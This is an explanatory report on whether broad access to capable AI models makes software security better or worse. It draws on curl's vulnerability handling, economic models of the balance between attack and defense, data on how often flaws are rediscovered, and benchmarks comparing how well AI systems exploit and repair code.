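# Does broad access to capable AI models make everyone safer? Security benefits, misuse and the evidence on the balance

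## How can one person's access to AI make other people safer?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can find mistakes in a program's source code that would let an intruder in. Developers use them to fix their own software, but criminals can also use them to break into other people's. A company that builds such a model can keep it in house, share it with a few partners, sell access to the public or publish it for anyone to download. Wider access makes people safer overall if it helps developers fix software more than it helps criminals break in.

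The argument that one person's access to AI can protect others relies on the economic concept of an externality, which is an effect of someone's action on people who had no part in it. A security externality is an effect of this kind on other people's safety, whether good or bad. Vaccination has a positive one because it also protects the people whom the vaccinated person would otherwise have infected. Most of the evidence about AI's security externalities comes from software security, where flaws, repairs and attacks leave dated public records.

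### One flaw, from report to repair

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet. Its core is a library, meaning ready-made code that other developers build into their own products. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. No company owns curl, and a small team looks after it.

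On June 10, 2026, a user called jjchuck reported a vulnerability in the curl library, meaning a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit. According to curl's *CVE-2026-11856* (2026), the public notice of the flaw, it was of medium severity and allowed an attacker to get past an authentication check by replaying captured data. It had been in the code since version 7.10.6, released in 2003. The notice does not name the tools jjchuck used, but AI very probably played a part. Stenberg wrote in April that almost every security report now involved AI, and by autumn that all of the hundreds received in recent months had.

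After receiving a report, the maintainers verify the claim, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch (code that removes the flaw), work out which versions are affected and draft a public advisory. They also obtain a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities, so that everyone who ships the library can refer to it in the same way. In this case, the repaired version, curl 8.21.0, came out on June 24 together with the advisory. Companies that build curl into their products could then pass the repair on to their customers, most of whom have never heard of curl and paid nothing for the work. The finder earned nothing from the project either, because curl offers no rewards for reported vulnerabilities.

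A vulnerability does no harm until somebody has an exploit, a working way to use it, and exploits can be hard to develop. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, using the company's new code scanner, reported one of the worst curl flaws in years. It might let a malicious server run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg explains that the attacker would have needed an upload of about 135 kilobytes, a particular sequence of memory allocations that differs from system to system, and an attack payload that fit in about 23 bytes. An attempt would most likely have caused a crash. The team still shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to release the fix sooner.

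Other people's safety depends a great deal on whether defenders or attackers learn of a flaw first. Strictly, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know or use before the defender knows of it or has disclosed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the word more loosely, for any previously undiscovered flaw. To keep attackers from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed, finders usually practice coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainers privately and publishing only when a patch is ready. For another flaw repaired in the June release, curl (2026) records a private report on May 6, advance notice to software distributors on June 17 and publication a week later. Willison (2026) reproduces a longer timetable for a flaw that the security firm Wiz found in the programming language PHP on August 19 with the help of Google and OpenAI models.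 Wiz reported it on August 24, the PHP team acknowledged the report on September 21, and patches arrived on October 21.

Publishing a fix opens a patch gap, the time between the fix becoming public and reaching users. During that time, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who feed each batch of curl fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same. Since October 26 the project has handled its less serious flaws in public from the start, to share the work among more people. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer window. Users get the protection for free, but only once the update reaches them.

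### Who produces the protection, and who pays for it

Advocates of access usually have four groups in mind, the most obvious being people who defend their own systems. A model gives an ordinary developer security expertise that, as OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, developers may normally lack. A firm that checks its internal network gets most of the benefit itself, though customers whose data it holds also benefit. When the defender maintains a shared library, everyone who relies on that library benefits. For example, AI scans of curl led to between two and three hundred merged bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026.

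Outside vulnerability finders such as jjchuck work on other people's code, and nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. Safety researchers study how AI models fail and how to prevent it, which helps users of later models and anyone a badly behaved model could hurt. External auditors check whether a developer's claims about a model are true. Their work serves the public, particularly people the developer overlooked. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that several kinds of safety research need the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine what it does. They add that access to weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

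Economists expect a shortage of any work whose benefits go mostly to people who do not pay for it. Bengio and colleagues apply this to society's defenses against AI harms in general, where the benefits are so widely spread that each party tends to invest too little. curl's former reward program suggests how large the gap can be. By Stenberg's count, the project paid a little over 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026, or roughly 1,150 dollars each. In 2020 its largest reward so far was 700 dollars, for a flaw that potentially affected users of almost every computer system. Stenberg recalls that days earlier Apple had paid a researcher 100,000 dollars for a flaw in Apple's own products.

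Broad access can ease this shortage by making it quicker and easier to search for flaws. If a search that used to take an expert weeks takes an amateur an evening, credit or curiosity may be reason enough to do it. This fits what happened at curl, which stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and by May was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. curl, at least, no longer lacks people to find flaws, but it is short of people to check and fix them. Stenberg has asked the companies that depend on curl to fund more people for that work.

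The flood also shows that a well-meant search can create work for other people. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Someone had to review every claim, and any assessment of the search should count that work as well as the repaired flaws.

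### Preventing attacks or moving them next door

A burglar who sees a new lock may try the next house, so the lock makes its owner safer but the neighbor less safe, and the number of burglaries may hardly change. Other kinds of protection also make other people safer. The best-known measurement of this effect concerns LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on and follow the signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so they have to consider that any car might.

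*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) compared auto theft in American cities before and after LoJack arrived. Every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). LoJack does not make the equipped car itself less likely to be stolen, so almost all of the prevented thefts benefit other people. Owners who installed it received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional unit was fifteen times its cost, yet few people bought one, which is a measured example of the undersupply problem.

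The result changes when thieves can tell which cars have the device. In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in four states and advertised that it had done so. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that the theft risk of the equipped cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without the program rose by about 22 a year, which offset 18 percent of the reduction. Total theft still fell, but the owners who bore the displaced thefts had no say in the program.

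Software protection can divert attacks to other people or protect them too. A company that visibly hardens its own network may send an opportunistic attacker to a weaker one. Repairing a shared library removes the flaw from every updated copy, so an attacker must target people who have not updated or look for a different flaw. How hard this is depends on how many flaws are left and how easily each side finds them (see the formal model of discovery). Broad access may also deter attackers somewhat as the hidden transmitter does, because an attacker holding a zero-day for later use cannot tell whether a volunteer with a model will report it first.

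The car research offers a useful method, which is to count victims across the whole population, including those who bought no protection. Its figures don't apply to computer security, because a thief takes one car at a time, whereas one exploit can work on thousands of machines.

### Grades of access

"Access" can mean several different arrangements. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that runs from models no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code. The scale is based on what a user can do with the model. Security also depends on who the user is, so this report adds a level for vetted access.

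| Grade | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | The developer's own staff | Control all use | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Monitor use, withdraw access | Anthropic's Mythos, spring 2026 |
| Public service | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface | Monitor use, block requests, close accounts | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
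| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Very little once copies are in circulation | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

Broad access means that people can use a model through a public service or open weights without proving a defensive purpose. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it, and no one can recall the copies. A public service leaves the developer some control, but that control is limited when users ask about software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a request to find vulnerabilities looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

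One person's use of AI can protect others even when access is restricted. The curl flaw reported on May 6 is credited as "powered by Mythos", a model that Anthropic let only selected organizations use at the time. The same June release fixed both this flaw and another that a stranger had reported under a pseudonym. Only finds that narrower access would have missed or delayed count as benefits of broad access.

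### Adding it up, and compared with what

That last point applies to the harm as well, and it gives the rule for the whole subject:

**net effect = harm prevented by added defense − harm added by misuse**

Each term is a difference from a named alternative. The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of the left-hand term, because finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have exploited it and users install the fix in time. The term is also smaller if attackers switch to other victims, because those victims are harmed instead.

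The net benefit of broad access depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that, compared with a world in which nobody has a certain model, broad access prevents 100 units of harm and adds 70. Giving the model only to vetted defenders would prevent 60 and add 5 through leaks and bad vetting. A rival's nearly as strong open-weight model would prevent 90 and add 66.

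| Alternative to broad access | Extra harm prevented | Extra harm from misuse | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 100 | 70 | +30 |
| Only vetted defenders have it | 40 | 65 | −25 |
| The rival's model is already public | 10 | 4 | +6 |

The model and its users are the same in every row. Two people who disagree about whether broad access makes people safer may agree on all the facts but be thinking of different rows.

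Kapoor and colleagues brought this point into the debate on open-weight models in February 2024. They used the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. In their six-step procedure, an analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defenses could meet it, and states the assumptions. They found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. They judged the marginal risk to be low at the time for automated vulnerability detection and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

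Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expected AI to favor attackers in the near term. The marginal risk method has held up better, but it measures only misuse and leaves out the benefits to defense. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, or count what is lost by holding one back.

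The alternative to broad access also changes over time. The National Academies think that limits on access can buy time for defenders but are unlikely to last as capabilities spread, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Vetted access may therefore be the right comparison for some months, after which the right comparison is a rival's model that anyone can download. But always using the latest rival as the baseline can hide accumulated risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk to the one before, can add up to a large one. If ten releases each add 4 units of misuse, the total is 40, though no single comparison shows more than 4. Defensive gains accumulate in the same way, so a fair count has to measure both from the same starting point.

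## When does giving both sides the same tool favor the defender?

Once everyone can use a model, developers and criminals can search the same code with it, and both find more flaws than before. Who gains depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker can achieve with a given effort, relative to the effort spent on defense. The idea comes from the study of war, where, as a rule of thumb, attackers must outnumber defenders three to one to break through a defended line.

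Scholars often treated the balance between offense and defense as a fixed ratio. They assumed that if $3 million of attacking forces could just overcome $1 million of defenses, $6 million could overcome $2 million. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that the ratio can shift as both sides spend more, even if their equipment stays the same. For example, an invader can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles the protection. A better tool for finding flaws works like extra spending on both sides, since each can search more code for the same money.

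### A contest over undiscovered flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula from economics that turns the two sides' investments into the attacker's expected success:

**E[S] = F(A, D)**

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. For software, they measure success as the number of zero-days (in the strict sense, flaws unknown to the defender) that the attacker acquires over some period. "The defender" includes everyone with an interest in patching, even strangers such as jjchuck, who reported the old flaw in curl.

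If the software contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the function becomes:

**E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

The term min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The other factor is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying them gives the number of flaws that only the attacker knows.

The formula depends on three assumptions: the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left.

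If a program has 100 flaws, an attacker with an effort of 10 finds 10 of them. A defender with an effort of 20 has missed 80 percent of those 10, so 8 zero-days remain.

| Change in effort | Attacker | Defender | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Both × 3 | 30 | 60 | 12 |
| Both × 4 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| Both × 4.5 | 45 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Only the defender × 3 | 10 | 60 | 4 |
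| Only the attacker × 3 | 30 | 20 | 24 |

Tripling both sides' effort triples the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds but only halves the share the defender misses, from 80 to 40 percent, so the attacker ends up with more zero-days. Going from three to 4.5 times the original effort raises the number the attacker finds by half but cuts the share the defender misses by three quarters, from 40 to 10 percent. Each further increase removes a larger proportion of the vulnerabilities the defender still misses. At five times the original effort, the defender finds them all and the attacker has no zero-days.

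The number of zero-days peaks at 12.5, when the defender has found half of the flaws. The attacker ends up worse off than at the start only if both efforts grow by more than a factor of (N − D)/D, which is four in this example. A defender who starts with 5 percent of the flaws rather than 20 percent would need more than nineteenfold growth. The same tool can therefore help attackers in a little-searched program and defenders in a well-searched one.

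Garfinkel and Dafoe also measure the balance by the effort an attacker needs for a given result. In the example, an attacker needs an effort of 1.25 to expect one zero-day when the defender's effort is 20, 2 when it is 50, and 10 when it is 90. As a share of the defender's effort, the attacker's effort falls from about 6% to 4%, then rises to about 11%.

The last two rows of the table show that the result depends heavily on equal growth. If only one side uses the tool, the number of zero-days is 4 or 24, depending on which side it is, so a difference in uptake can matter more than the tool itself.

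### Four conditions for the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find it in ground invasions too. An attacking army can mass its troops at a gap in a thinly held front, but as both armies grow, the defender eventually fills the front. They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern, although it can also occur without them:

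- Full defense of any one point stops the attack there. A repaired flaw, for example, is useless to an attacker.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead at one or more points.
- The attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something worthwhile if it succeeds at one.

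The second condition is harder to meet, and missile defense probably fails it. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, the ship fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 missiles get through. If both sides fire three times as many, 7.5 get through, and the number keeps rising with the size of the battle. The ship could reverse this only by filling every possible flight path with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) for future work.

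### Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it

In the published model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose instead that repairs are slow, and the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds. If the attacker's effort is 45 and the defender's is 90, the defender finds 90 of the 100 flaws and fixes 45, leaving 55 open. The attacker finds 45 flaws, of which 24.75 on average still work, compared with 4.5 in the original model. Some of these working flaws are no longer zero-days, since the defender knows about them, but they are just as useful for breaking in.

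If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, equal growth in effort no longer helps it at any level of effort. The attacker has 9 usable flaws at the starting point, 21 after both sides triple their effort, and 50 once both have found everything. The real share fixed may be even lower than half. *SoK*, a review led by the US standards agency NIST (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that outside maintainers have fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws reported to them in bulk.

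Some people who find flaws never report them. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010), model two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can report it, which protects both countries, or keep it for a future attack. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1, but an unrepaired flaw also exposes the public in both countries to crime. If the states are equally skilled and the harm from crime is below one third, both keep their flaws secret. Above that level one of them reports, but it is stable for both to report only in the extreme case where the harm equals 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula would count a flaw-hoarding state's effort as part of the attacker's. In the example, moving 5 units of effort from the defender to the attacker raises the number of zero-days from 8 to 12.75.

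Even a correct count of zero-days does not measure harm. CyberScoop reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Most flaws cause no harm, so halving their number may prevent very little if the dangerous ones remain.

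A falling count of zero-days can also mislead, because an attacker who needs only one may be barely worse off. With efforts of 45 and 90, the expected number is only 4.5, but the chance that the attacker has at least one is above 99 percent.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The assumption that both sides search independently bears on whether reporting flaws is worthwhile at all. In 2005 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that attackers seldom find the flaws that defenders report. Publishing a flaw along with its fix sets off attacks on everyone who has not yet updated. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, in which case a period of secret attacks comes before the public ones. If p is the probability that an attacker finds it, disclosure reduces the expected cost of intrusions only when:

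**p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks**

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must be above 80 percent.

Rescorla estimated p from 1,391 vulnerabilities published in the years around 2000. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should have found fewer as the software aged. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they were introduced, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. The stock therefore seemed either very large or very slow to shrink, which would make an attacker unlikely to find any particular flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model matches Rescorla's conclusion at low levels of effort, where the defender has found too few of the flaws to hinder the attacker, but differs from it as effort grows.

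Later research weakened Rescorla's case without overturning it. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and found that its stock of flaws was shrinking. A larger dataset then showed that the decline began later and was slower than first estimated. In a dissertation, Ozment also reports strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do find the same flaws.

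Two 2017 studies estimated how often different parties independently find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND analyzed a private collection of zero-days dating from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the percentage that others independently discover and disclose within a given time. According to CyberScoop, the rate was 0.87 percent after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The RAND study also measured how often flaws became public, which may differ from how often two parties secretly held the same one. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug records for browsers, Android and other software, and estimated a higher rate of 15 to 20 percent within a year.

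In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the chance that the defender has also found one of the attacker's flaws is D/N. If the yearly rates are treated as rough estimates of D/N, both efforts would have to grow more than sixteenfold with RAND's figure, or about four- to sixfold with the other, before defenders gained. Lbath and colleagues count 2.3 times as many published vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. If attackers' finds grew by the same factor and nothing else changed, attackers would still be gaining.

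But overlap has also increased, because people using similar models find similar flaws. In April 2026 Willison quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Tarreau said reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Duplicate reports from different people now arrived daily, which he called "something that never happened before." Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, saw independent groups report the same flaw before its agreed publication date. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, described duplicates arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). Linux Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blamed "enormous duplication" on people running the same tools.

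Controlled tests suggest that separate searches overlap heavily on familiar flaws and much less on difficult ones. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 vulnerabilities already discovered by the AI system of the researchers' company, AISLE. In four attempts, the best model found 65. When the models also received a briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Of the 21 found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common on websites. Nine of the 11 missed were in C, the language of much of the internet's basic infrastructure. The researchers told the models which files to examine, so the test probably overstates how often people searching a whole program would find the same flaw.

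Even the same model can report different findings when a scan is repeated. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran identical scans five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs, but 80 of the 161 other findings appeared only once. Some of those 80 may have been false alarms, but the result suggests an attacker could repeat a defender's scan with the same model and find something the defender missed.

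Garfinkel and Dafoe raise the possibility that highly optimized tools will produce more overlap between the flaws each side finds than searching by hand does, and their analysis shows that greater overlap favors the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker with an effort of 10 has no zero-days against a defender with an effort of 20, instead of 8. If only the attacker triples its effort, it has 10 instead of 24. The real effect is probably smaller. Duplicate reports come only from people who report what they find, and nobody knows how closely criminals' finds match theirs. The formula also ignores who finds a flaw first and how long the repair takes to reach users.

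Growing overlap in the flaws that different people find also changes Rescorla's calculation. If an attacker is almost certain to find the same flaw, waiting to disclose it only adds a period of secret attacks. In May, Torvalds proposed that the kernel project treat every security bug found by AI as public (quoted in Tarreau 2026, *Documentation*), and Linux maintainers now ask for this. In October, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. According to Lbath and colleagues, attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

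The third assumption, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, also looks too simple. In the AISLE test, a single attempt found on average 68 percent of what the same model found in four, so later attempts added less. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that such diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern, because they slow both sides.

### New code refills the stock

Programs keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. Some practitioners think the surge of flaw reports in 2026 will pass once AI has searched the existing code. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this yet. From July to October 2026, severe bugs at least ten years old came to light at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. Outside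 the Linux kernel, however, they know the age of only 2 to 3 percent of flaws, so the number of old flaws left to find may be shrinking in programs whose flaws they could not date.

The outlook for defenders is less hopeful in a model where new flaws keep arriving than in one with a fixed stock. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares a world without AI with one in which AI makes attack, defense and the arrival of new flaws all four times as fast. The number of open flaws settles at the same level in both, but it rises substantially if the defenders don't use AI. The equal levels depend on the assumption that AI speeds up the arrival of new flaws as much as it speeds up attack and defense. If AI helped programmers find old flaws without adding new ones at the same pace, defenders would do better.

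*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds a growing population of attackers for each flaw. The expected total number of exploits then stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the repair of flaws. Faster patching therefore cannot make up for falling behind in discovery, or vice versa.

### More attacks against more layers

An attacker who uses an unknown flaw to get past one defense may still face passwords, restricted permissions and software that watches for suspicious behavior. AI could put these defenses under much greater pressure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that replacing human labor with AI could produce far more attacks. Existing automated attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a defense that stops the first attempt usually stops the rest, but AI agents could try a different technique each time.

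Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), works out how many layers of defense this would take. If each of n layers fails with probability p, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The probability that at least one of m independent attempts succeeds is:

**L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ**

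If a defense has ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of success. Keeping the risk that low against a million attempts, 200,000 times as many, would take about 25 layers, or two and a half times as many. This is because more attempts raise the risk roughly in proportion, while each extra layer cuts it by more than half.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have beaten stays beaten until the defender notices the intrusion, removes the attacker and repairs everything. If 100,000 such attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of at least one breach is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of attackers would roughly double that risk. Doubling the number of layers, their difficulty or the detection rate would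 reduce it to around one in a hundred million.

The relative speed of the two sides matters far more than the number of attacks. In another version of the model, each layer only delays attackers while defenders look for them. If detecting an attacker takes as long on average as breaking one layer, an attack on ten layers succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. If attackers become twice as fast but defenders don't, it succeeds about once in 150. If both sides speed up equally, the odds of each attempt stay the same, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time.

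These results are encouraging for organizations that can build many separate layers. A flaw in a website open to the internet may have only one or two defenses behind it, and Lohn notes that adding layers can annoy users, slow down work and cost money. The results also depend on the layers failing independently, so ten layers that open with the same stolen administrator password count as one. Lohn describes the models as simplifications, and Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any proposed defense against an attacker using a language model.

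### Why cyber conflict has no single balance

A model of flaws or layers covers only part of the conflict between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the wider literature that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender. Some of the opposing arguments describe the same situation. For example, attackers must get past every defense, but they need to succeed only once. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose the target and the timing. Defenders also have to keep their systems running reliably and usually face more bureaucracy.

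Lohn asked how each argument would change as AI improves, and did the same for 48 other propositions about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn lists 44 expected effects, some good for attackers and some for defenders, and concludes that no single answer fits all of cyber conflict. The balance between attackers and defenders can also refer to different things, including the money each side spends, the damage attacks cause, the influence a country gains by threatening them, and the inconvenience of security measures such as remembering many passwords. AI could reduce the damage from attacks while making them more expensive to prevent, and analysts using different measures would then disagree about who had gained.

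Lohn thinks it is more useful for policymakers to ask how to shift the balance toward defense than which side it favors now. Bengio and colleagues list research funding, deployment standards and decisions about access to models among the factors that will shift it.

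## Can defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws leaves defenders worse off. To keep up, they need good repairs, which AI models can now attempt, and people with time to check, publish and install those repairs.

### How well models repair software on their own

A model may have read about a well-known flaw during training and remember the fix, so tests on published flaws can overstate its skill. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders*, reduced this problem by using five test environments whose flaws had no public solutions. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth was a protocol variant they had built. Seven AI systems, each a model with software that lets it use tools, had three hours per task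 to write an exploit or a repair. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to leave the program working.

Systems scored higher on repair than on attack in two of the five environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32) and lower in the other three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. In the third, attacks averaged 0.60 and repairs 0.08.

The systems that did better at repair than at attack were mostly just weak attackers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had almost the same repair score (0.23 and 0.22), but Sol's attack score was only 0.13, compared with 0.60 for Opus 5.

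Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The attacker and defender received the same information about each crash.

| System | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Repair minus attack, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
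| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

The one positive difference is statistically inconclusive, with a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to +15.1. GPT-5.5 produced 40 more exploits than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. The averages also obscure large gaps for some types of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired 11.

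In this test, a repair passed if it stopped the known exploit. This is a weak standard, because attackers can often exploit the same flaw in another way. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried further exploits after the first had stopped working. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18 percent). An interval is a period of testing during which the code didn't change, and some intervals came before the defender had finished working.

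In the hardest version, the attacking system could read the defender's patch before trying again, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. This is weaker evidence against the defenders than it looks, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent of each other. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. However, the defending systems also judged their own repairs poorly. Of 12 repairs they declared complete in the nonpublic environments, nine scored below full marks.

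Two tests from 2025 had made repair look easier. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. In BountyBench, which used 40 real flaws that companies had paid rewards for, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code repaired 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. Both tests used planted or already published flaws, and both judged repairs largely by whether they stopped known attacks. Models have also become much better at attacking since then, so exploitation could now outpace repair even if repair has improved too.

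None of these scores measures how much AI helps people. Heldt and colleagues use "help" to mean what a system achieves by itself. Measuring help in the ordinary sense would require giving the model to some maintainers and not to others, doing the same with attackers, and comparing the results. A maintainer who knows the program might be able to finish a repair that scored zero. Telling the systems where in the code to look raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments, which suggests that such knowledge may help. A skilled attacker might likewise get a failed exploit working, while one who could have written the exploit anyway saves only time.

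### Why attack may be easier to automate

In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the Futurum Group, attributes models' weakness at repair to how they are trained. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the result, because they can then train on many thousands of automatically graded attempts. A computer can grade an exploit by running it to test whether it works. Grading a defense the same way would require showing that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of. Montenegro therefore expects more capable models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it.

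The argument is strongest for tasks such as spotting an intruder in a busy network, where even people may disagree about what counts as success. It is weaker for repairing code. Montenegro accepts that a computer can check whether a particular flaw is fixed, and developers can add every new exploit to their tests. The 92 intervals show the limits of these checks, but the researchers also ran a better test, so one was available.

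### Sorting true reports from false ones

Remediation, the whole process from a reported flaw to a repaired computer, begins with triage, in which a maintainer works out whether the report is true and how urgent it is. AI first disrupted triage by producing false reports. During 2025 and early 2026, curl received a flood of chatbot-written reports of flaws that did not exist, some of them in functions the chatbot had made up. By the time curl ended its rewards, fewer than one in twenty reports were valid, according to the summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

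A false report takes almost no effort to send and might earn a reward, but a volunteer has to read the code to refute it. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't end the problem.

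Companies that run reward programs for others saw some of this too. In July 2025 TechCrunch reported that HackerOne was getting more false alarms written by language models. Its competitor Bugcrowd was receiving about 500 more submissions a week, most of them prepared with AI, but had not yet seen a big rise in worthless ones. Curl received useful reports as well. By January 2026 Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

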